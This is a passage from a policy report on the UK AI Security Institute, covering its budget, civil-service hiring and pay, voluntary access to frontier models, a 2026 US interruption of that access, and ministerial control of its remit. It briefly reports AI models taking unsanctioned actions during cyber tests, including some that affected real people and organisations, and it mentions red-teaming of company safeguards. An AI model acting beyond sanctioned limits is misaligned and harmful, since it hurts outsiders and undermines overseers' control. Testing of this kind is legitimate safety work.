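An arm's-length body would probably also have got a hearing for a warning as serious as the one in November. The Bank of England, a statutory institution with considerable independence from ministers, flagged risks from frontier AI in the same month. The National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ and not to the Cabinet Office, features throughout Narayan's September statement and supplied much of its practical advice. Clifford's role in 2023 is stronger evidence, because he advised the prime minister on how to build the taskforce while chairing an arm's-length body.

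A directorate's advantage is greater in routine daily work. Irving recalled that in his first few days officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Ministers share unfinished drafts more readily with their own officials than with an outside organisation, and small changes to a draft can matter more than a public report months later. Burnham could also tell the institute to prepare standards for Miami without negotiating a contract or asking a board. An arm's-length body on good terms with the department could do such work, but each request would be more formal and there would probably be fewer of them.

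Irving also wrote that only some of the institute's work is good because it happens in government, and that some is good because AISI is an independent research organisation full of talented people. The Inspect software is mostly an example of the latter, since a university could have written it. Advice on a draft international agreement clearly benefits from AISI's place in government.

Irving wrote that the room for useful action seemed to contract in the years after he joined, then expanded enormously. AISI was a government directorate throughout, so its legal form cannot explain these changes. Advances in AI and ministers' changing priorities probably each explain part of them. Sunak secured the institute access to AI companies in 2023, and Burnham has put the subject at the top of his G20 agenda, but neither had a legal duty to listen to the institute.

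The institute has nevertheless kept its access to ministers as people have changed posts. Sunak, a Conservative, and his two Labour successors all kept it in government. Burnham received the November letter two months after Leung gave up her full-time post as his adviser, although she remained the institute's vice-chair. Ministers now have practical reasons to consult the institute, mainly that it employs people who have tested the models in question. They would have the same reasons to consult a statutory body with the same staff, provided it could have hired those people.

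## Budget, hiring and pay inside the civil service

To hire people who could have worked at an AI company, AISI needed money and permission to make exceptions to the usual civil service rules. Its parent department supplied the money. Permission came from the Treasury, which controls the highest public salaries, and the Civil Service Commission, which independently regulates how departments recruit.

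### From the Spending Review to the institute

Every few years the Treasury holds a Spending Review, which sets how much each department may spend in the years ahead. Ministers in AISI's department then divide its budget among its programmes, including AISI.

The most recent spending review, in June 2025, fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. The government counts research as investment, so AISI's plans run to 2029–30. In October, DSIT (2025) published a plan to give the institute £60 million a year for four years, or £240 million in total, to "maintain current operations".

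| Period | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial sum for the taskforce |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | Allocation at the start of the year |
| 2025–26 | About £69 million | Final budget |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | Planned budget |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Planned budget |

The £100 million of 2023 is hard to compare with the later figures because it was not an annual budget and the taskforce was also meant to spread the use of AI. DSIT (2025) set the £66 million allocation in April 2025, and AISI still quotes it on its website. The £69 million is inferred from the memorandum on the 2026–27 Estimate, in which DSIT (2026) described the new £60 million as a cut of £9 million, or 13%, from the previous year's final budget. AISI's budget therefore grew by about £3 million during 2025–26, then fell to £60 million, below the original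 £66 million.

AISI's actual spending in 2025–26 is less clear. DSIT (2026) repeated the £240 million commitment in its annual report, but the report's breakdown of spending by main area has no line for the institute. The department's AI group underspent its investment budget by £21.3 million that year, but DSIT attributed this to a supercomputer project, so the figure is little help in estimating what AISI spent.

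A flat £60 million budget also loses value as prices rise. If inflation runs at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27. Not all of DSIT's research bodies had flat budgets, as the department planned to increase ARIA's by more than 80% over the same period.

The November 2026 Budget will probably improve AISI's funding. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not give AISI's share or the number of years the money must last, so the size of the improvement is not yet known outside government. A tenth of the money would nearly match the institute's budget for a full year.

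The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £200 million cannot include AISI's whole settlement, which was £240 million. It may cover only new money, or mainly cyber defence, and adding it to the institute's budget would be a mistake.

### What a minister can move without a vote

Parliament does not vote on AISI's budget. It voted on separate limits for DSIT's day-to-day and investment spending, and on the cash the department would need. AISI's £60 million was about 0.4% of the main investment limit for 2026–27, which was £15.2 billion. Spending on AI came under the heading "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", along with broadband and the communications regulator Ofcom, so MPs who wanted to protect the institute had no separate budget line to defend.

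The £60 million appears in the memorandum because the Commons science committee had asked for figures on research. DSIT warned that these figures were not a firm spending commitment. In its October 2025 plan, it had also described the allocations as a guide. The department could move money between years, reallocate underspends and drop work that was not delivering the expected results.

A DSIT minister could have moved, say, £10 million from AISI to quantum computing without asking Parliament, because both count as research and fall under the same investment limit. Moving the money to day-to-day spending would have required Parliament to approve a revised Estimate, because Parliament sets a separate limit for that spending.

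The Treasury ring-fences some budgets, which stops a department from using savings there to cover costs elsewhere without Treasury permission. DSIT's ring-fenced items for 2026–27 included £49.8 million for Sovereign AI, a programme that invests in British AI companies. AISI was not on the list, so the department could move the institute's money more easily. The ring fence covers loans and share purchases in general, so Sovereign AI's inclusion doesn't mean that ministers valued start-ups more than testing.

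DSIT explained the 13% cut in only one sentence, saying it was in line with the Spending Review settlement, and Parliament approved it as part of a much larger total. Being a minor item in a large budget can also help the institute, since the same flexibility allowed the small increase the year before.

A minister who wanted quick savings would find it easier to cut AISI's grants to outside researchers than its permanent staff. Grants under the Alignment Project can end with 30 working days' notice, while permanent staff have employment rights and redundancies cost money. The move to the Cabinet Office gives AISI no more protection, because the Cabinet Office works under the same Estimates system.

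### Hiring by exception

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. Normally a department advertises a job, judges all the candidates against the same criteria and appoints the best one. This guards against ministers and officials giving jobs to their friends, but it takes time, and at senior levels it tends to select insiders. *Civil service appointments down by 38%* (Markson, 2025) reported that 74% of people appointed to posts at director level and above through externally advertised competitions in 2024–25 were already civil servants. The jobs may explain this as much as the process does, because experience of government is an advantage in many of them.

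According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI researchers normally go from applying for a job to starting it in one week. AISI raised the slower pace of civil service hiring with the Commission in 2024. DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to work fast towards an urgent goal and needed technical skills that the rest of government did not have.

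Section 12 of the Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it or when the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. AISI's case plainly fell under the first ground.

A department usually needs the Commission's approval for each exception at Pay Band 2 (director, two levels below the permanent secretary) or above. AISI and the Commission piloted class approvals, in which the Commission gives permission for several jobs before the department has chosen anyone to fill them. The department can then make each offer without returning to the Commission.

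The approval covered only certain types of role, and candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. DSIT had to report the details of each appointee regularly so that the Commission could check that DSIT was keeping to the terms. The pilot began with a few people. As AISI improved its assessments and reporting, the Commission raised the number of exceptions that DSIT could make, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

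The Commission is a regulator describing its own scheme, which it presents as a success. It may well be right, and its account includes a supportive quotation from AISI's Jade Leung, but it gives no figures for how much faster the institute hired or how many candidates still turned it down.

The best public count comes from the Civil Service Commission's six-monthly list, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*. The edition for April to September 2025, which also has some October entries, names 15 people at AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several software engineers. An engineer would not usually rank as a director, but the list also includes people whose pay reaches director level, which then began at £100,000.

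The list's other 18 entries are all secondments, in which an outside employer lends someone to the government, and most are lawyers lent to the competition regulator. AISI was the only organisation on the list to hire people directly on temporary contracts. AISI's full number of class appointments since 2024 must be higher than 15, because the list covers only part of that period and leaves out lower-paid staff and names the Commission has withheld for confidentiality.

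Owen (2025), chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, reported in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* that the Commission had considered 442 exceptions across the civil service between January and November 2025, 176 of them at Pay Band 2 or above. That total may exclude class appointments, since the Commission does not consider them one by one. After a review of its procedures, the Commission began publishing a monthly list of senior exceptions.

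All 15 AISI appointments were for 24 months, so the first contracts will end in about spring 2027. Anyone who wants to stay will normally have to win an open competition or obtain further approval. To some extent, class approvals therefore postpone the competition rather than remove it. A two-year post may suit a researcher who plans to return to a company or university, but it is a poor way to keep someone who has become hard to replace.

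AISI also has more freedom than most of government to hire foreign nationals. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI offers technical jobs to people of almost any nationality and promises to sponsor visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Security vetting limits this freedom. The standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher new to the UK could start on some projects at once but might wait years to join the most secret work.

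The institute still uses the ordinary recruitment process for its most senior posts. When it advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer in June 2026, candidates had to submit a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then had an informal discussion, a take-home task and a session with staff before the final panel interview. This process takes more than a week, but speed matters less when hiring a leader than when hiring an engineer with competing offers.

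### What the institute pays

AISI's pay can depart far from the normal scale, as its two leadership posts show. The Director leads on policy, national security and operations, while the Chief Research Officer leads on science. AISI described them as equal co-leaders, but it offered the Director £100,000 to £162,500. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000, which is at least £67,500 more.

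| Post or pay band | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| Pay Band 1, deputy director, 2026–27 | £86,000–£117,800 |
| Pay Band 2, director, 2026–27 | £105,000–£162,500 |
| Pay Band 3, director general, 2026–27 | £135,000–£208,100 |
| AISI Director, June 2026 | £100,000–£162,500 |
| AISI Chief Research Officer, June 2026 | £230,000–£240,000 |
| DSIT permanent secretary, 2025–26 | £170,000–£175,000 |
| Chief of the Defence Staff, September 2025 | £230,000–£234,999 |

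The Director's salary range is that of Pay Band 2. Its lower end was already out of date, because the *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) had raised the minimum to £105,000 from April. The Chief Research Officer's salary is above the top of every band and at least £55,000 more than DSIT paid its permanent secretary, who ran the department.

A department needs approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before it advertises a salary above £174,000, with a few exceptions. AISI presumably had that approval. Such salaries are unusual, but the Treasury has agreed to similar sums for other civil servants with skills that are hard to find. According to the government's *Salaries of senior public officials in post as at 30 September 2025*, the technical director of the Submarine Delivery Agency earned between £220,000 and £225,000 while graded as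 a director. The head of Defence Equipment and Support earned more than £300,000.

Other technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". AISI tells applicants that the allowance is part of their normal pay and that the term is civil service jargon. However, the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to an employee's pension and nothing on the allowance. On the Chief Research Officer's minimum salary of £230,000, that contribution comes to £66,631 a year.

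AI companies almost certainly pay their best researchers far more than this. They usually also offer shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. The government has no shares to offer, so AISI competes with early access to models from several developers, freedom from pressure to build products, and the chance to influence policy. These benefits appeal most to people who already care about the institute's mission and can afford the lower pay.

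The problem is probably worse for its managers. Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (2026) reports that the Senior Salaries Review Body, which advises the government on pay, found that senior civil service pay had fallen behind pay for comparable jobs in the public and private sectors. This made recruitment especially hard in Pay Bands 1 and 2. AISI's Director is in Pay Band 2 and so is offered an ordinary salary, although the institute offers an exceptional one to its top scientist, who is the Director's equal partner.

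The normal pay rules also give the Institute little to offer a senior manager who wants to leave. A department can pay a Pivotal Role Allowance to keep someone in a specialised post, but not to attract someone new. It must show a real risk that the person will leave, for instance because a recruiter has approached them. Total spending on the allowance must usually stay within 0.5% of the department's pay bill for senior civil servants. DSIT had 208 of them in March 2026, so the limit for the whole department was probably under £200,000 a year, which a single offer from an AI company could exceed.

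Bonuses are small too. From 2026–27 a department can pay a senior civil servant bonuses of up to £10,000 each during the year, double the previous maximum. Performance payments above £25,000 in a year need the Chief Secretary's approval.

### Staff numbers and turnover

AISI had roughly 200 to 250 staff in the first half of 2026, of whom more than 100 were technical. The range comes from two of its own job advertisements. The March advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* gave a total of around 250, while the June advertisement for a Director gave approximately 200. The institute may have shrunk, which would fit with the smaller budget, but it is at least as likely that the higher figure included contractors and secondees or was rounded up.

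The best turnover figures cover the whole department. In 2025–26, 12.8% of staff left DSIT's core department, excluding its broadband agency, and about half of those left the civil service. At that rate, AISI would lose around 26 of its 200 staff a year. Its real rate could easily be higher, because many of its staff have two-year contracts and attractive offers elsewhere. If nobody on a two-year contract stayed past the end of it, about half of them would leave each year.

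The leadership is better documented, and it has changed a good deal. AISI's careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In December 2025, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that he had joined as Director only a few months before. AISI advertised his post in June 2026. By the end of that November, de Zoete and Burnikell were signing letters as its directors.

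AISI seems to have needed a new Director within about a year of Beaumont's arrival. His reasons for leaving are not on record, and pay may not have been a factor. In its June advertisement, AISI asked candidates to commit to at least three years, though as an expectation and not a binding term. It asked for only one year from the Chief Research Officer, perhaps because few leading AI researchers would promise more.

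### What came from being a directorate

Of these advantages, the budget depends most on AISI's legal form. Ministers could add a few million pounds to it during the year without a vote, but they could cut it just as easily.

AISI hired quickly under an exemption from the recruitment rules that apply to it as a directorate. DSIT created the need for this exemption by choosing that form, and then worked hard to solve the problem. The merit requirement in the 2010 Act applies to AISI because its staff are civil servants, and it would also apply if the institute became an executive agency. Most non-departmental public bodies employ people who are not civil servants, so they don't need the Commission's permission to recruit quickly.

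AISI's high pay also required an exemption, and it would still have needed one outside the department, because Treasury control over salaries reaches well beyond the civil service. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury had to approve the salary of the British Council's chief executive, who earned between £265,000 and £270,000 in September 2025. Separate bodies can sometimes pay much more. AWE, the nuclear warhead body, paid its chief executive more than £465,000, though without a pension. AISI might have won similar freedom outside the department, but it would have had to negotiate for it.

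DSIT's support probably made the exemptions easier to get. The department wrote the business case for class approvals, and Leung credited those approvals with bringing specialists into one of the government's highest-priority programmes. A small public body that ministers cared less about might have waited longer for an answer. This advantage came more from political backing than from legal form, although the two tended to go together at AISI.

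Being a directorate also takes up managers' time. AISI said its deputy director could spend the morning on Treasury processes and the afternoon discussing AI models with engineers. They also have to secure buildings, computing power and permission to use software, and manage the relationships across government that these require. A separate institute would still need buildings and computers, but it would probably spend less time asking other officials for them.

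Bodies outside AISI control the exemptions and can withdraw them without changing its budget or purpose. The Treasury could refuse the next high salary, or the Commission could return to approving senior hires one by one. The Commission gave the larger hiring allowance to DSIT, which no longer exists, so the Cabinet Office will need its own arrangement if AISI is to keep hiring in the same way.

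## Testing companies' models without the power to demand them

AISI has the staff and money to test advanced models, but it can test an unreleased closed model only if the developer agrees. Developers agree because of public promises, written understandings with the government and good relations with the institute's researchers, none of which a court would enforce. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to hold back their new models, and British ministers had to persuade it to change its position.

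### What the companies have agreed to

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and a group of governments backed government testing of new models before release. In the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, companies went further and promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their "home governments" and other bodies those governments thought suitable. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government, so neither company promised in Seoul to show its models to Britain.

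AISI's access to models was patchy at first. In spring 2024, after it had begun pre-deployment testing, several large developers had reportedly not given it a model before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. In May, a committee of MPs called the lack of access a "major concern", Research Professional News reported.

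DSIT later signed memoranda of understanding with individual companies, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. The memoranda also cover matters beyond testing, such as the use of AI in public services and investment in Britain, which gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with the companies. On security, OpenAI agreed to share technical information with AISI, and Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas for joint safety research. AISI and the company involved still have to agree the terms of each test.

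### What the institute receives and what it can publish

A developer can help testers most by sharing a version of its model that customers cannot get. When AISI tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated network, it used a version without the cyber safeguards found on Anthropic's general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model with its safeguards on may refuse the task, and the tester then learns little about what it could do for an attacker who bypassed them.

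AISI also tests the companies' safeguards. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists in tricking AI systems who help Anthropic and OpenAI find weak points. CyberScoop reported that both companies said American and British government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities this way. OpenAI said it had given the British team non-public prototypes of safeguards.

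Companies rarely announce how many days the institute had with a model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a test was thorough or rushed.

AISI has become bolder about publishing. In its first technical results, in May 2024, it used the names of colours in place of the models' real names. In April 2026 it named Anthropic's Mythos preview as the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, with three successes in ten attempts. On 4 August it published a much less flattering report on Mythos 5, about the testing incident that Narayan later had to explain to MPs. The model's unsanctioned actions had affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

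No statute requires AISI to get a company's consent before it publishes. But a company can ask for confidentiality as a condition of access, and the detailed terms are mostly not public. AISI also has good reason to withhold some results, because a full account of how it defeated a safeguard would help others do the same.

A company that declines to take part faces no penalty. AISI can usually test the public version after release, but with the safeguards on and without the developer's help. It can't do even that when a company releases a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

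### The interruption of autumn 2026

In June, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June a minister in the House of Lords cited AISI's early access to both models as evidence that Britain was not a bystander. A peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw them from anyone who was not an American citizen. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request.

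On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times, which broke the story about a week later, reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received this one. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said AISI still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In private, officials worried that American companies were turning protectionist.

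On 24 September Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relates that a senior official told Politico the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra unless American officials had already finished testing it. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

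Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. When it announced the model, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, so the most likely reason is the US government's wishes. It is less clear what happened with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company would confirm it.

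AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the August incident while it tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and rethought how it designed the tests. It did not resume most of this work until around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For most of September, it could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had supplied the model, though it could have run other tests.

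The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office announced that AISI's scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of advanced AI models" after work with developers and the US government. That description could include models already on sale, so it does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. By late November the institute had evaluated at least one newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

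Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he also warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

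### What another legal form would have changed

An Act that only established AISI would not have obliged Anthropic to hand over its model. The experience of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, suggests that statutory status alone would have helped little. EU legislation establishes ENISA and gives it legal personality, but ENISA negotiated for months before it could start testing the older Mythos 5 in September, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1. AISI, a unit inside a ministry, had obtained Mythos 5 before its release.

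A separate body might even have found it harder to regain access, because a minister, Narayan, did the lobbying. He would probably have lobbied on behalf of a statutory institute too, but it would not have been part of his own department.

A legal duty on companies to provide their models would have mattered more. The White House had only made a request, so a company with a legal duty in Britain could have replied that it had no choice. A developer that wanted to cooperate with both governments might have welcomed that. The duty would have helped much less if Washington had turned the request into a binding export restriction, as it had with Mythos 5 in June. A company facing conflicting legal orders would almost certainly obey the government that could stop it from selling its products anywhere.

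An agreement between the British and American governments comes closest to addressing what went wrong. It could set a time limit for American reviews, or let British and American testers work alongside each other so that neither had to wait. The United States already has agreements with the main developers and could add British access to them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic.

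Britain would bargain from a weak position, partly because the American review process is not public. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies would see the details of the voluntary framework that governs it. An agreement could also be fragile, since the 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes did not prevent the September 2026 request. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but no British court could make the White House comply.

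### Whether a British duty would reach an American developer

Parliament can make laws about what people do abroad, but courts assume it has not done so unless the Act makes this clear. In a 2021 case about the engineering company KBR, the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its ordinary powers to demand documents that the American parent company held overseas, even though KBR had a British subsidiary. A loosely worded duty to hand over models could fail in the same way against OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both have offices in London.

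The simplest way to write the duty would be to bar companies from offering a model to customers in Britain until AISI had tested it. In practice, a foreign developer would have to submit its model before release or give up its British customers. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign developers that put general-purpose models on the European market.

But such a duty would not have applied to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's announcement described the model as available only to certain organisations in the United States, so there was no British release to delay. Governments may most want to examine the models that companies keep from the general public, and a rule tied to sales would not cover them, nor would it cover models that a developer used only internally.

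Parliament could instead require any developer with a business in Britain to submit its most capable models, wherever it trained or released them. That would close the gap in law, but it would be difficult to enforce. When the communications regulator Ofcom demanded information from the American message board 4chan under the Online Safety Act, the site did not provide it and refused to pay the £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, so they would be more likely to comply, but their models would still be on servers in another country. Ministers could most easily enforce the duty against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and it would be perverse if the main effect were to penalise a developer for being based there.

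### Trust or compulsion

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how much companies have shared. Some have let officials test models with the safeguards off or study unfinished safeguards, which is more than a cautious lawyer would advise. They do so partly because AISI's researchers find flaws that the companies can then fix, and can draw on secret knowledge that the companies lack. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling such outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", but also warns that companies could face a patchwork of competing national regimes.

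It is reasonable to worry that companies would share less under a legal duty than they do voluntarily, but there is little evidence for it. Companies might hand over only what the law required, and officials would have to define in advance which models counted and what access meant. Those definitions could soon be out of date. Voluntary access can be extensive, but that does not show that a duty would reduce it. Bank supervisors have had legal powers to demand information for decades, and they still learn a great deal from ordinary conversation with the banks.

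The case against relying on companies' goodwill became much stronger in September 2026. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right about that, American users also lose when AISI is left out.

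Critics also fear that AISI will soften its findings to keep its access. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI published its report on Mythos 5, but pressure from Washington explains the decision better than retaliation does. AISI's testers had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published its own long analysis of the incident in October. The fear remains reasonable, because officials could quietly tone down a finding and leave little public trace, but AISI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence against it.

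Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, doubts that early access can last under any arrangement. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset, and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against his view, since the US government gave way within weeks. But his argument also suggests that compulsion would be risky, because a British law requiring access to American models would look much more like foreign control than voluntary testing does.

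Narayan has left the option open. In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he was speaking about AI risks in general. A duty tied to the British market would probably be worth having for models sold in the UK, provided ministers also negotiated with Washington over models not sold there. If those negotiations failed, AISI could still test open-weight models and those already on sale, but its warnings would come later.

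## Independence: who decides what the institute studies and publishes

Ministers decide what AISI is for and could stop it from publishing a result, but they seem to leave most scientific decisions to its staff. The clearest exception came in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute and ruled out some of the work an earlier prime minister had given it.

### The remit and the renaming of February 2025

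No Act defines AISI's remit, so a minister can change it with a speech or a letter. Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, so the announcement was bound to look political.

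Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public would expect of such an organisation, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and a programme on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products are safe and work as claimed.

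He also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was only partly true. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had put both safety and security within the institute's scope in 2023, and Rishi Sunak's government had listed bias and misinformation among the risks it would examine. In February 2024 the institute published examples of AI systems producing biased results. Fortune (2025) reported that it had also invited grant applications on the topics it was now dropping. But its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards, so bias was never its main subject.

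Kyle wrote in his letter that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. This added little, because open-source systems had been in scope from the start. The letter also described a real addition, a criminal misuse team he had launched to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation in London, was the most widely quoted critic. He told reporters he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He cited scandals over biased AI in countries including Australia and the Netherlands, and told LBC it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.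 Kyle partly answered this in his letter to Onwurah by naming the other programmes, but Birtwistle's concern remained fair because neither was designed to test the most advanced models before release.

Kyle's letter kept the possibility of AI escaping human control within the institute's scope, and the institute has since put a good deal of money into alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Fortune was therefore mistaken when it also asked Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, why the institute no longer focused on the subject.

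An elected minister can reasonably narrow the remit of a small research team, and there is a good case for concentrating on the worst risks. But Kyle was able to do this without consulting Parliament, which received his formal explanation only afterwards. A future minister could widen the remit just as easily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and acknowledge that this would take "a conscious political decision".

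### Appointing and removing leaders

AISI's director is a civil servant, so the rules on appointment by merit apply. For a senior post, ministers can usually agree the job description and meet the shortlisted candidates, but a panel ranks them. A minister who lost confidence in the director would normally ask the permanent secretary to find someone else. Employment law would give the director some protection against dismissal, but little against a transfer to another job.

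Officials can also fill the post temporarily. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director in autumn 2025, and that AISI confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ when Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026. Beaumont's short stay therefore doesn't suggest a quarrel with ministers.

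The chair has less protection than the director because DSIT appointed Hogarth to the role for fixed terms. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists a first term of 18 months from June 2023, then about another year. A minister who wanted a different chair could let the term run out without giving a reason.

DSIT was much stricter about Hogarth's investments. He sold his shares in three companies within the taskforce's scope, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He gave up any personal profit from a fourth company, Stability AI. He still works at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope.

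An arm's-length body can have the same problem. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, planned to take a job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had agreed safeguards under which Clifford could do both jobs. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford announced his resignation two days later. In both cases a permanent secretary approved the safeguards. Clifford's position at an arm's-length body made no obvious difference to how the department handled the conflict, and public criticism seems to have ended it.

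### Choosing the research

AISI's research leaders appear to choose most of the projects within the remit, because ministers let them. The Civil Service Code, which sets standards of conduct and has a basis in the 2010 Act, forbids officials to frustrate a minister's decision by declining to carry it out. A researcher can argue against an instruction but must follow it if it is lawful.

Some publicly funded scientists have stronger protection. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. The principle is that decisions about individual research proposals are best made after experts have assessed the proposals' quality, for example through peer review. The Act doesn't cover research inside a department, so no equivalent rule protects AISI's choice of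 projects.

Other departments also influence the programme. The Home Office is a partner in the criminal misuse work, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps assess whether AI's scientific abilities could have military uses. In a statement on the renaming, Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using AI in defence, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could make such systems look ready before they were. AISI doesn't certify systems, so her warning is mostly about how ministers might use its results. That use would matter a great deal if the defence ministry treated a favourable test as permission to deploy a model.

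### Publishing the results

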